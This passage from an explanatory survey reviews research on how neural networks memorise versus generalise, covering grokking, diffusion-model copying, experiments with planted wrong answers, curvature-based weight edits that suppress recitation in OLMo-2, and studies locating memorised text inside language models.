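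Madhow and Wang extend the proof to training sets with some wrong answers. For each wrong answer, they add a narrow spike, which is close to a data-point feature, to the small network. They use the spikes only to prove that a suitable small network exists, and do not claim that a randomly chosen network contains them. The guarantee is weak for wide networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the error is the width multiplied by the share of wrong answers. With a width of 100 and 1 per cent wrong answers, the bound is 1, which any network satisfies.

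The theorem makes it less surprising that many different optimisers find solutions that generalise, but it has no bearing on what a network learns first. Nobody can draw networks this way in practice, and real training doesn't behave like a random draw. If it did, networks without weight decay would not rely on lookup tables for so long.

### Diffusion models generalise first

Diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove noise, go through the two stages in the opposite order. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained them on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale portraits. In their main network, the generated faces reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images. Copies of training images appeared later, after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images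 and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping training between these two points gives good new faces without copies.

A larger dataset delays copying even when the network sees each image just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues trained with the whole dataset in every step, and the number of steps before copying still grew in proportion to the dataset's size. They ran this test because, with batches of a fixed size, 300 steps per image amounts to the same number of views of each image for any dataset size, so less frequent views alone could have explained the delay.

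Their explanation is that the general part of the solution is smooth and the part specific to the training set is not. When little noise remains, a denoiser that copies training images has an output that switches abruptly from one image to the next. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before abrupt ones.

Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a simplified network with a fixed random first layer. In this network, gradient descent learns each direction separately, at a speed proportional to its strength, so a direction with a hundredth of the strength takes a hundred times as long. The directions fall into two groups by strength. The strong ones carry the general solution, and their strength doesn't depend on the number of training examples. The weak ones carry the details of the training set, and the time needed to learn them grows in proportion to the number of examples.

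The separation is less clean than these two times suggest, because the partial copying that Garnier-Brun and colleagues found begins before whole copies appear.

### What decides the order

Training first finds whichever solution the network can learn faster with the given data, design and optimiser. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two speeds separately for transformers that learned modular division. They timed how long a network took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information, and how long it took to generalise to new divisions.

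Small networks generalised before they could have memorised, and they showed no delay even when they had enough capacity to store every answer. Larger networks did both faster, but memorisation time fell more steeply with size. On one fitted curve, a dataset that fills 40% of a network's capacity takes about 1,000 epochs to memorise, and one that fills 10% takes about 37. Grokking began near the network size at which memorising became faster than generalising. Across ten clock sizes, the predicted and observed starting points ranked almost the same, although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The measured time to generalise may include some memorising, so the two processes are not fully separate.

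The form of the input also affects which solution training finds first. In the usual set-up, every number has its own input, so the inputs for different numbers don't overlap and their sums are easy to store separately. Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, which makes the inputs overlap. Accuracy on training sums and new sums then rose together, without weight decay. For diffusion models trained on portraits, the inputs already overlap heavily because all portraits share the general structure of a face, and learning this structure reduces the error on every image.

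Which solution lasts depends on what further training can still improve. In modular addition, the table and the rule both fit the training set perfectly, so a secondary preference, such as a preference for small weights, can decide between them. In a diffusion model, copying gives a lower training error than the general solution, so training eventually moves towards copying unless someone stops it early or the dataset is too large for the network to store. Wrong labels in a classifier's training set similarly push training towards memorising, because the rule alone cannot fit them.

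## Experiments that dissect how networks fit wrong answers

A network that reproduces wrong training answers but still gets new examples right must contain both a rule and a way of making exceptions to it. If researchers add wrong answers to the training data for a task with a known rule, they know which examples the network has to memorise and what it would otherwise have answered. They can then change parts of the trained network and see whether the rule, the exceptions or both stop working.

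Maini and colleagues used mislabelled photographs, but nobody can write down the rule for recognising a cat. In arithmetic or simple logic, researchers know both the rule and the intermediate steps, so they can look for those steps inside the network. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) used one arithmetic task and one logic task.

### Two tasks with planted errors

The first task was adding two numbers between 1000 and 4999. Du and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 of the 16 million possible sums. In 2,000 of the training sums (5 per cent), they replaced the correct answer with a random number that differed from it in every digit. For example, they replaced 5485, the answer to 3012 + 2473, with 7143.

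The other task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text stated that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. To answer a new question like this, the network has to work out the intermediate person, here Drew, whom the question doesn't mention. Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had a randomly chosen person as the answer. This task needed an eight-layer network.

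Both networks ended up almost perfect on the correct training answers, the planted answers and new questions. Planting errors in 2 or 10 per cent of the sums gave similar results.

The analysis of the addition network concentrates on the first digit of the answer, because the exception seems to take effect there. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit for a memorised problem, the network completed the correct answer almost perfectly, although its training data had only given a wrong answer to that problem.

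### The correct answer comes first

By step 4,000 of 12,000, the addition network gave the true answers to nearly all the corrupted sums. The planted answers began to replace the true ones only after step 5,000. The question-answering network followed the same order, although it never got all the corrupted questions right. This is the reverse of the order in grokking, where memorising comes first.

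Du and colleagues then asked whether the network still computes the correct answer after memorising the wrong one. They used a method called the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step directly to the activations of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. At layer 2, just before the final layer, this gave the true first digit for about 50 per cent of the corrupted sums and the planted one for about 10 per cent. At the final layer, the figures were about 0 and 100 per cent.

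Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22 per cent of the time, so 50 per cent is well above chance. But adding the thousands digits and ignoring any carry also gets the first digit right half the time, so the network may have worked out only part of the sum by layer 2. Even so, it was doing arithmetic that favoured a different answer from the one it then gave.

For the questions about people, Du and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the activations. At layer 5, the probe found the true answer to just over 30 per cent of the corrupted questions, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. They also trained a much larger network on the addition task, using the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B design. This network also computed the correct answer first and overwrote it in later layers.

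### Removing the intermediate person

The network may compute the correct answer without using it to recall the wrong one. The questions about people can test this directly, because a network could in principle map the words of a question directly to its planted answer without identifying the intermediate person.

Du and colleagues trained a probe to identify the intermediate person from the activations at one layer, then removed the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10 per cent of the time, which usually took at most three rounds. They then ran the rest of the network on the altered activations. For comparison, they removed a random direction or the average direction for intermediate people.

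Removing the intermediate person substantially harmed the network's recall of the planted answers, especially at layer 2, and harmed its ability to answer new questions correctly even more. So the network uses the intermediate person even when recalling a wrong answer unrelated to that person.

But Drew alone can't be enough to retrieve it. On average, 20 of the dataset's 8,000 questions share the same intermediate person and second relation, and nearly all of them have the same correct answer. To give a planted answer to only one of them, the network must combine the intermediate person with something specific to that question, such as Adam's name. This suggests that the network stores the exception as a correction to its general computation.

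### Overlapping circuits

Du and colleagues also compared the circuit for planted answers with the circuit for new questions. They estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed to an answer, and kept enough of the most important ones to recover 90 to 99 per cent of the normal effect on the output. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and the circuit for new questions was often a subset of the one for planted answers.

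This is weaker evidence than the removal of the intermediate person. The memorising circuit for addition included very many connections, and a circuit that covers most of a network will contain almost any other circuit. Shared connections also don't prove that one computation depends on the other.

Another test blocked attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. In the addition network, two important heads read the thousands digits of the two numbers, and two others read the hundreds digits. Blocking the thousands heads badly damaged the first digit of new sums but had a smaller effect on planted answers. Blocking the hundreds heads only mildly affected new sums but harmed planted answers about as much as blocking the thousands heads did.

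The difference makes sense because the hundreds digits affect the first digit of a true sum only through a carry, but they are as useful as any other digits for recognising a particular sum. Du and colleagues concluded that the network spreads each memory over many parts of the input instead of using a lookup table, in which retrieval should fail if part of the key is missing.

The result counts against a table that requires an exact match, but a less strict detector could also work with some digits missing. Without the hundreds digits, the other six still distinguish about 78 per cent of the training sums from all the others. A detector that adds up evidence from all eight digits would still respond to those sums, but more weakly.

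The toy network of Henighan and colleagues recognises its examples this way, by adding up contributions from all their active inputs. Suppose we remove inputs that make up a fifth of an example's squared length. If the network has stored five examples by the exact construction, a remaining input of strength 0.4 is output as 0.28. If it has stored 30, the much larger negative bias reduces the output to zero. How gradually a memory fades therefore depends on how tightly the network packs its examples, and gradual fading doesn't rule out data-point features.

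### One neuron and one wrong sum

To see how neurons changed during memorisation, Du and colleagues compared the finished addition network with a copy saved at step 1,000, when it still gave the correct answers to the corrupted sums. They put the old activations back into the finished network one neuron at a time and measured how much each replacement weakened recall.

One of the corrupted sums was 3536 + 4028, with the planted answer 6108 instead of 7564. Before memorisation, the neuron that mattered most for this sum was strongly active when the result lay between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it kept the same general pattern, with more noise, but its activation for this sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. The true result lies in the range where the neuron is normally active, so suppressing it helps the network give a different answer.

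Du and colleagues call these exceptions "outlier heuristics", after earlier findings that language models do arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a rough rule, such as responding to a range of results. The researchers show similar shifts for other sums, but always in the most influential neuron, so a typical neuron probably changes less.

They also replaced the activations of whole layers with the old ones, without changing any weights. Doing this in the higher layers sharply reduced recall of the planted answers but hardly affected new sums. Even activations from an unrelated sum did little damage in the lower layers. The network therefore makes its exceptions mainly by adjusting higher-layer neurons that already help to carry out the rule.

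### Which parts of the data-point theory survive

The experiments contradict two parts of Henighan and colleagues' theory, at least for planted errors:

- **Data-point features instead of generalising ones.** The networks still use generalising features on the examples they have memorised, and recall partly depends on those features.
- **A separate detector that supplies the whole answer.** Recall doesn't run along its own path from the input to the stored answer. It uses intermediate results and neurons that also serve the rule.

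An adjustment specific to one example remains. A neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs. If it is suppressed for 3536 + 4028 but not for most other sums with similar results, its inputs must contain something that distinguishes this sum. This acts as a data-point feature, except that it produces a correction instead of a complete answer. The private features in the rules-and-facts model of Farné and colleagues similarly supply only part of the difference between the rule's output and the given label.

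The experiments did not test whether the network stores these adjustments in superposition. But if each of the 2,000 planted sums has its own direction, many of those directions must overlap, because the activations passed between layers have only 256 dimensions.

The toy network could not have shown this dependence on general computation, because its small training sets contain no general rule to build on or contradict.

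### Recovering a rule from mostly wrong answers

When only 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, the rule dominates both the training data and the network's output. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) made up to 80 per cent of the answers wrong. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the possible sums in modular addition on a 113-hour clock.

With 80 per cent of its answers wrong, the training set contains about 1,280 correct answers and 5,100 wrong ones. The rule is still learnable because the wrong answers are off by 112 different amounts, and each amount occurs only about 46 times.

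Wide networks memorised these wrong answers and performed poorly on new sums. To find out whether the networks had learned the rule anyway, Liu and Lu examined the weights. Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the possible answers. In a network that follows the trigonometric rule, each list is a wave with a single frequency. Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and removed all other frequencies from its three lists.

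The filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, even when 80 per cent of the training answers were wrong. A second network made from the discarded parts could still reproduce many of the wrong answers but performed poorly on new sums.

The filter forces every neuron into the form that the rule requires, but it doesn't ensure that the neurons add up to the correct answer. They do so only if the starting phases of the two input waves sum to the phase of the output wave. With random phases, the neurons' contributions would largely cancel. The phases in the trained networks approximately satisfied this condition, so training had found the rule.

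Liu and Lu also replaced the ReLU in the trained networks with a function that squares its input. Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, but the networks recalled fewer of the wrong answers. Recalling those answers seems to depend more on the exact shape of the ReLU than applying the general rule does.

A similar filter had a smaller effect on a transformer. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer, accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8 to 87.8 per cent and recall of wrong answers fell from 100 to 36.8 per cent.

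### Neurons that serve both purposes

An earlier experiment suggested a cleaner division. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to add on a 97-hour clock, after replacing 35 per cent of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network fitted the wrong answers and still got nearly all new sums right.

Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how strongly its weights were concentrated on a few frequencies. The scores formed two groups. When they removed neurons starting with the lowest scores, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but still followed the rule. Starting with the highest scores had the opposite effect. Separate sets of neurons seemed to handle the two tasks.

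With strong enough weight decay, the memorising neurons almost disappeared. The network first fitted all the training answers, then unlearned the wrong ones and gave the correct answers to the corrupted sums instead, so its training accuracy fell to about 65 per cent.

Liu and Lu tried to separate neurons in the same way under heavier noise. They ranked neurons by Doshi and colleagues' score and by a new measure called neuron strength, which estimates the largest effect a neuron can have on the output and doesn't require the rule to involve waves. They then kept however many top-ranked neurons gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correct sums.

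In wide networks, the neurons selected for the rule did not overlap with a group of low-ranked neurons that could reproduce the wrong answers. Keeping only the selected neurons improved accuracy on new sums, mainly when the noise was light, but it helped much less than filtering the frequencies of the full network. Liu and Lu also applied the filter to the selected neurons alone. This still did worse than filtering the full network, so the discarded neurons must have carried part of the rule.

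The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Doshi and colleagues started with a network that already got nearly all new sums right, so removing the memorising neurons only had to preserve its accuracy. Under heavy noise, selecting neurons has to raise a low accuracy, and it cannot remove memorised information stored in the neurons it keeps. Doshi and colleagues' main network also squared its hidden values, while Liu and Lu mostly used the ReLU.

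Liu and Lu's networks also differed from Du and colleagues' in fitting wrong answers slightly faster than correct ones at the very start of training. Liu and Lu attribute this to training on the full dataset at every step, which can give each wrong example a stronger push when wrong examples are the minority. They expect the effect to weaken with smaller batches, like those Du and colleagues used.

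As a check, they trained a network on MNIST digits with 5 per cent wrong labels. After one pass, its accuracy was 10.87 per cent on the wrong labels and 2.86 per cent on the correct ones. This result is weak support, since guessing among ten digits would give 10 per cent. By the second pass, the network was far more accurate on the correct labels.

### Separate directions in shared neurons

The rule and the exceptions may be separable even if they share neurons, because features in superposition share neurons but have their own directions, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

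Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) for three ordinary sums, and (2.5, 1.5) for a memorised one. The rule uses the total of the two activations, and the exception depends on their difference. That difference is 1 for the memorised sum and 0 for the others. Removing either neuron damages both the rule and the exception. Removing the difference turns (2.5, 1.5) into (2, 2), which erases the exception but leaves the rule intact.

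Liu and Lu's frequency filter does something similar by separating the rule from most of the memorised information within each neuron, but it works only because they knew what the rule looks like. Du and colleagues removed directions that represent the intermediate person but did not look for a direction specific to a single planted answer. A direct test would be to remove such a direction and see whether only that answer changes back to the correct one.

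Experiments on images suggest that general information can also remain readable when the rule is unknown. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained classifiers on data in which about 72 per cent of the labels were wrong. One network trained on MNIST digits had a test accuracy of 34 per cent. They then found the main directions of its activations for each label and assigned each new image to the label whose directions fitted it best. In the later layers, this method was right more than 80 per cent of the time, although it used the same corrupted labels. It can work because the errors are spread across the digits, so about 28 per cent of the images labelled "3" are really threes, while each other digit makes up only about 8 per cent.

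Ketha and Ramaswamy's follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), reduced each label to a single direction in the last hidden layer and used these directions as the network's output weights. In most cases this improved accuracy on new images without further training, but it often failed for ResNet-18, the most modern design they tested. Their original method scored well above chance even on untrained networks, so some of the readable information comes from the images themselves.

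Language models may also have separable directions. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that one direction distinguishes questions that require reasoning from those that require recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts this but questions whether the direction stays the same when training continues. This direction relates to recall in general rather than to any one memorised example.

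### From planted errors to ordinary memorisation

Du and colleagues and Liu and Lu trained their networks from scratch on narrow tasks, whereas large language models are usually fine-tuned on a new task after pretraining on a vast amount of text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) examined pretrained models fine-tuned with wrong labels. Their early layers stayed very similar to those of models trained on correct labels, and the wrong labels mainly affected layers with more information about the task. This result is compatible with a late correction, but it doesn't show how the models store individual wrong answers.

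Random errors are also artificial. Real mistakes are often nearly right or follow a pattern, so a network might fit several of them with one shared adjustment. Planted errors contradict a rule that the network can learn, so researchers can look for the correct answer beneath the memorised one. When a model recites a phone number or a line of poetry, it can still build on its knowledge of digits or grammar, but there is usually no rule-based answer for it to override.

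## Where language models keep recited text

Recited text has no underlying correct answer to look for, so researchers need another way to identify the weights that produce it. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used loss curvature, which is how sharply the error rises when the weights move in a given direction. They found that recitation depends on weights with low curvature on average over many texts. Removing those weights stopped most recitation and left much of the model's reasoning intact.

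### Average curvature, step by step

The method applies to the MLP blocks of a transformer, the layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately. Each block contains large weight matrices. A matrix W turns a list of activations a into outputs Wa. Let g be the list of rates at which the loss changes with each output.

Suppose one adds a small multiple of the matrix u vᵀ to W. This component reads the activations along a direction v and writes the result along a direction u. For a single token, the loss then changes at the rate

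(u · g)(v · a)

The average square of this rate approximates the curvature along the component if g is calculated for answers sampled from the model's own predictions, so the calculation needs no labels.

An exact account of the curvature would need a table with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two small tables for each matrix. Their procedure has five steps:

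1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and calculate the averages A = E[a aᵀ] and G = E[g gᵀ].
2. Find the main directions v_j of A, with strengths μ_j, and the main directions u_i of G, with strengths λ_i.
3. Rewrite W as a sum of the components u_i v_jᵀ, each with its own coefficient.
4. Rank the components by their estimated curvature, λ_i μ_j.
5. Keep the highest-ranked components until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the coefficients of the others to zero.

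If the input directions have strengths 9 and 1 and the output directions have strengths 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The largest accounts for 72 per cent of the total. A threshold of 60 per cent therefore keeps that component and removes the other three.

### Why a sharp memory looks flat

Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature, not low. If a model has stored an example exactly, a small change to the relevant weights ruins its output for that example. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that when image generators began copying training images, the copied images had higher curvature than the rest.

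The two findings are compatible because one concerns single examples and the other an average. In a set of 1,000 examples, moving the weights along a private direction might affect only one memorised passage, with a curvature of 100, while moving them along a shared direction affects every example, with a curvature of 1 for each. Averaged over all the examples, the curvature is 0.1 along the private direction and 1 along the shared one.

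| | Curvature for the memorised passage | Curvature for each other example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private direction | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shared direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The private direction is a hundred times sharper than the shared one for the memorised passage but ten times flatter on average, so the procedure removes the private direction first.

Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that they "largely cancel", but curvature measured by squares is never negative, so it can't cancel. If the same passage made up ten of the 1,000 examples, its private direction would average 1 and rank level with the shared one. Very common passages should therefore survive the edit. A few sample outputs fit this. The edited model still continued the preamble to the US constitution correctly, but it wrongly placed the Dursleys of the Harry Potter novels at "Privet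 Drive, London". These prompts were hand-picked, so they only illustrate the point.

K-FAC can also dilute a private direction twice, because it averages the activations and the gradients separately. Suppose the curvature of 100 comes from a squared activation of 10 and a squared gradient of 10, and both are zero for the other 999 examples. Each average is 0.01, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 0.0001, while the exact average is 0.1. Its estimate for the shared direction is still 1. Real directions overlap more than this, but the approximation may separate private weights from shared ones better than the exact average would.

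### Recitation after the edit

Before removing anything, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly different texts activate the ranked directions in the language model OLMo-2 7B. At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, memorised passages activated the bottom half of the directions 23 per cent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26 per cent more strongly than memorised passages did.

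They then edited two weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60 per cent of the curvature. One test used training passages that the unedited model could continue exactly for 48 tokens. In another, the model had to supply the last eight tokens of historical quotations. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

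| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Balanced Subnet, an earlier method, learns which weights to switch off by training on examples of text to forget and text to keep. It worked well on passages like those it had trained on, but much less well on the quotations. The curvature edit does not use a list of passages to forget, although the researchers used some memorised passages to choose the layers. They used the quotations only for testing, so 16.1 per cent is the more informative result.

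The singular-value edit ranks the parts of a matrix by size, without using any data. It did about as well as the curvature edit on the 7B model, so the language results for that model don't show that curvature is essential. The evidence for curvature is stronger in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, where the curvature edit left 27.7 per cent of the quotations intact and the singular-value edit left 39.6 per cent.

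Exact recitation is also a fragile measure, because a single wrong token counts as failure. A damaged model that still got each token right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 48-token passage only 8.5 per cent of the time. Modest damage at each step could therefore explain much of the fall to 3.4 per cent. The same damage would leave 66 per cent of the eight-token quotations intact, so it can't explain the fall to 16.1 per cent.

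The vision experiment is cleaner because the researchers knew which labels the model had to memorise. They trained a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images, on ImageNet with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. They then edited its first and last layers, keeping 75 per cent of the curvature.

| Vision transformer | Unedited | Curvature edit | Singular-value edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
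| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

After the curvature edit, the network classified the mislabelled images correctly almost as often as new ones, as if it had barely been trained on their wrong labels. This result agrees with the experiments on planted errors, in which general information remained in the network despite the memorised answers. It also shows why the edit helped the classifier but hurt the language model. Memorised wrong labels are useless for classifying new images, but a language model's rarely used weights can hold information that helps it predict new text.

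In vision transformers trained with more weight decay, the ranked directions generally separated memorised images from ordinary ones more sharply, with a jump at a weight decay of about 0.3.

### From recitation to reasoning

The edit to OLMo-2 7B did not affect all abilities equally.

| Task | Share of the original score retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
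| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model's score fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The model could still use a fact from the prompt, but it was worse at recalling one. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent of its original value for questions about who runs a company, but barely changed for questions about the largest city in a country.

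In arithmetic word problems, the edited model sometimes reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. For one problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model and ended with 20 + 80 + 160 = 220. Its score on GSM8K, a set of such problems, fell from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent. On an arithmetic test with several operations in each problem, which is outside the ranges in the table, its score fell from 29.2 to 11.6. But its score on evaluating expressions such as "not True and False" rose from 76.4 to 81.2.

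General damage doesn't explain this pattern, because Balanced Subnet raised perplexity slightly more yet left GSM8K at 61.0 per cent and TriviaQA at 76.6. Differences in scoring may explain part of it. A multiple-choice question needs only one right choice, which the model can guess, whereas a sum needs several exact digits and recitation needs a long run of exact tokens. The activations are better evidence because they don't depend on scoring. Simple sums and trivia questions activated the low-curvature directions much as memorised text did, while questions with a supplied fact activated them far less.

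This gradient does not fit well with a theory that has only two kinds of feature. Average curvature reflects how widely a direction is used, not whether it helps on unseen examples. A mechanism for carrying digits is a generalising feature because it works on sums the model has never seen. But if only one text in a thousand needs it, its average curvature may be as low as that of a stored passage. Similarly, the name of a company's chief executive is useful in any new text about that company, however few there are. Data-point features are then at the narrowest end of the gradient.

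Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether OLMo-2 has memorised particular sums or calculates them precisely with weights that few other tasks use. Either would produce the losses they found, so a low-curvature direction may still be in use. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC in the opposite way, writing new information into low-curvature directions to preserve general abilities. This should protect whatever the sampled text uses often, but rare facts and arithmetic may depend on the same directions.

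### Competing locations

The curvature edit points to MLP blocks about three quarters of the way through the model. Other researchers have found recitation elsewhere. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small 12-layer model. For memorised paragraphs, more of the gradient was in the lower layers, and one attention head near the bottom stood out. It attended mainly to rare words, such as "Washington" or "email". Replacing one such word in the prompt could spoil up to 45 of the next 50 tokens.

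Stoehr and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients made the model forget memorised paragraphs at least as well as fine-tuning all the weights. Fine-tuning a random 0.1 per cent did not work. They still concluded that many layers and components contribute to memorisation.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, doubt that any weights are dedicated to recitation. They trained Pythia models on passages new to the models. They then replaced the activations at one position in the prompt with activations from unrelated text, and checked whether the next recited token changed. Only some of the tokens depended on the prompt in this way. The model produced the others by ordinary prediction, as it might predict "America" after "the United States of". The models also generally memorised longer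 stretches of normal text than of the same text with its tokens shuffled, which suggests that they use their knowledge of language to recite.

In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) measured how unevenly recitation is spread over a text. They compared each token's probability under a model with its probability under a reference model that had seen the text less. In a sentence giving someone's phone number, both models give "is" a high probability after "phone number", but only a model that has stored the number gives its digits a high probability. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the tenth of positions with the largest advantage over the reference model accounted for between 30 and 89 per cent of the total advantage. A large advantage at a single position can also reflect ordinary learning, so the method doesn't label tokens as memorised.

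If a model can predict many tokens of a recited passage without having memorised them, a search that treats every token alike will find general language mechanisms as well as whatever is specific to the passage.

### Why the locations disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from studies examining different parts of the model, since a study can't find recitation in a part it leaves out. Merullo and colleagues edited only MLP weights, while *Guess or Recall?* (2025) used only attention weights and lists this as a limitation.

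The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the same models in two ways in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They estimated how much each group of weights contributes to learning a memorised sequence during training, and the contribution was largest in the lower layers and, among layer types, in the MLP blocks. But when they removed the most influential individual weights by setting them to zero, most of those weights were in the attention layers. In Pythia-1B, removing about two in every 100,000 of the internal weights was enough to stop the model reciting the 64 sequences they studied. The input embeddings, which turn tokens into activations, also changed a great deal in training, but removing weights there damaged ordinary prediction as much as recitation.

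Zeroing a single attention head in the first layer of the same model left it able to recite only 6 of the 64 sequences. The average loss on other text rose by 0.25, a 28 per cent increase in perplexity, compared with 20 per cent for the curvature edit to OLMo-2 7B. The head more plausibly carries information that the model needs to retrieve any of those passages, since one head is unlikely to hold the wording of them all.

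Eichin and colleagues found no single head with this effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, though they searched only the heads in three layers. These models may have several heads that do the same job.

Where a model keeps recited text also depends on the type of model and text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared six families of models. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with the average of the others in its layer, and recorded which heads mattered most for each recited sequence. They then listed the top fifth of heads for each sequence or domain and compared pairs of lists, measuring overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 11 per cent.

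- Within one domain, such as code or legal text, the average overlap was 58 to 97 per cent, depending on the model.
- Between domains, it was 14 to 52 per cent.
- Models in the same family had similar distributions of important heads over the layers, but different families did not.

A head that matters for reciting code in one model may therefore be a poor guide to how another model recites poetry. Chen and colleagues also used the logit lens, as Du and colleagues did for planted errors. Recited and other tokens both became likely only in the later layers, but recited tokens reached higher probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers prepare the information and later ones turn it into words. This would reconcile the evidence for attention heads in low layers with the evidence for MLP blocks in high layers, but it is still a hypothesis.

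Often, a model has more than one set of components whose removal suppresses recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed attention heads that a model did not need for a language benchmark, without using any memorised text to choose them. Removing 396 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads reduced the number of sequences it recited from 20,000 to 2,875 and slightly improved its perplexity on the benchmark, from 7.56 to 7.32. Choosing heads with another benchmark gave a different set, and removing that set also suppressed most recitation.

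Removing 396 heads at random cut the number to 4,326, but perplexity rose to 18.30. Almost any large removal stops most recitation because recitation is so fragile, so the useful finding is that some removals do this without harming ordinary prediction, at least on the benchmark used to choose the heads. Similar caution applies to layers. In OLMo-2 7B, the singular-value edit changed layer 21 and had almost the same effect as the curvature edit to layers 23 to 25.

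Methods sometimes partly agree. In image generators, the heads chosen in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) included 61 per cent of the neurons that another method had linked to memorised prompts. This overlap is stronger evidence of agreement if the paper's method selected few heads, because a larger selection would include more of the neurons by chance.

### What removing weights can prove

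In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ask how much a successful edit reveals about where a model stores information. If removing a set of weights stops a model from reciting a text, those weights contributed to the recitation in that model, but they did not necessarily store the text.

Suppose an attention head in an early layer passes the name "Dursley" forward, and a later MLP block uses it to produce "Privet Drive". Removing the head stops the recitation, even though the address is stored in the MLP block. If two heads pass the name forward, removing only one of them does not stop the recitation, so a search that tests one head at a time will miss both.

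The text may also remain in the model after recitation stops. Merullo and colleagues found that their edited model reproduced 6.6 tokens of a memorised passage on average, but 13.3 when they shifted the position of the prompt. They do not claim to have fully removed the memories, and expect that further training could bring them back. Huang and colleagues ran similar tests on older methods for making models forget, and found that these methods often failed to remove the text and also made the models worse.

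The information stored in a language model can stay nearly the same while the model gets worse at using it. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language models further training and measured how well a linear probe and the model's own output step could each predict the right next token from the activations at each layer. The probe's score changed by at most 0.10 nats (a unit of information), while the output step's score fell by as much as 0.83. The experiment used answers to mathematics problems, not recited passages, but a model that stops reciting could have changed in the same way.

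Researchers can test a localisation method properly if they already know which weights store the text. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) made models memorise new sentences while allowing only a small, randomly chosen set of MLP weights to change. All five methods they tested showed some ability to find those weights. The methods ranked in the same order on a second test, which removed neurons linked to passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Removal therefore provides some evidence of where text is stored, though it can mislead in a particular case.

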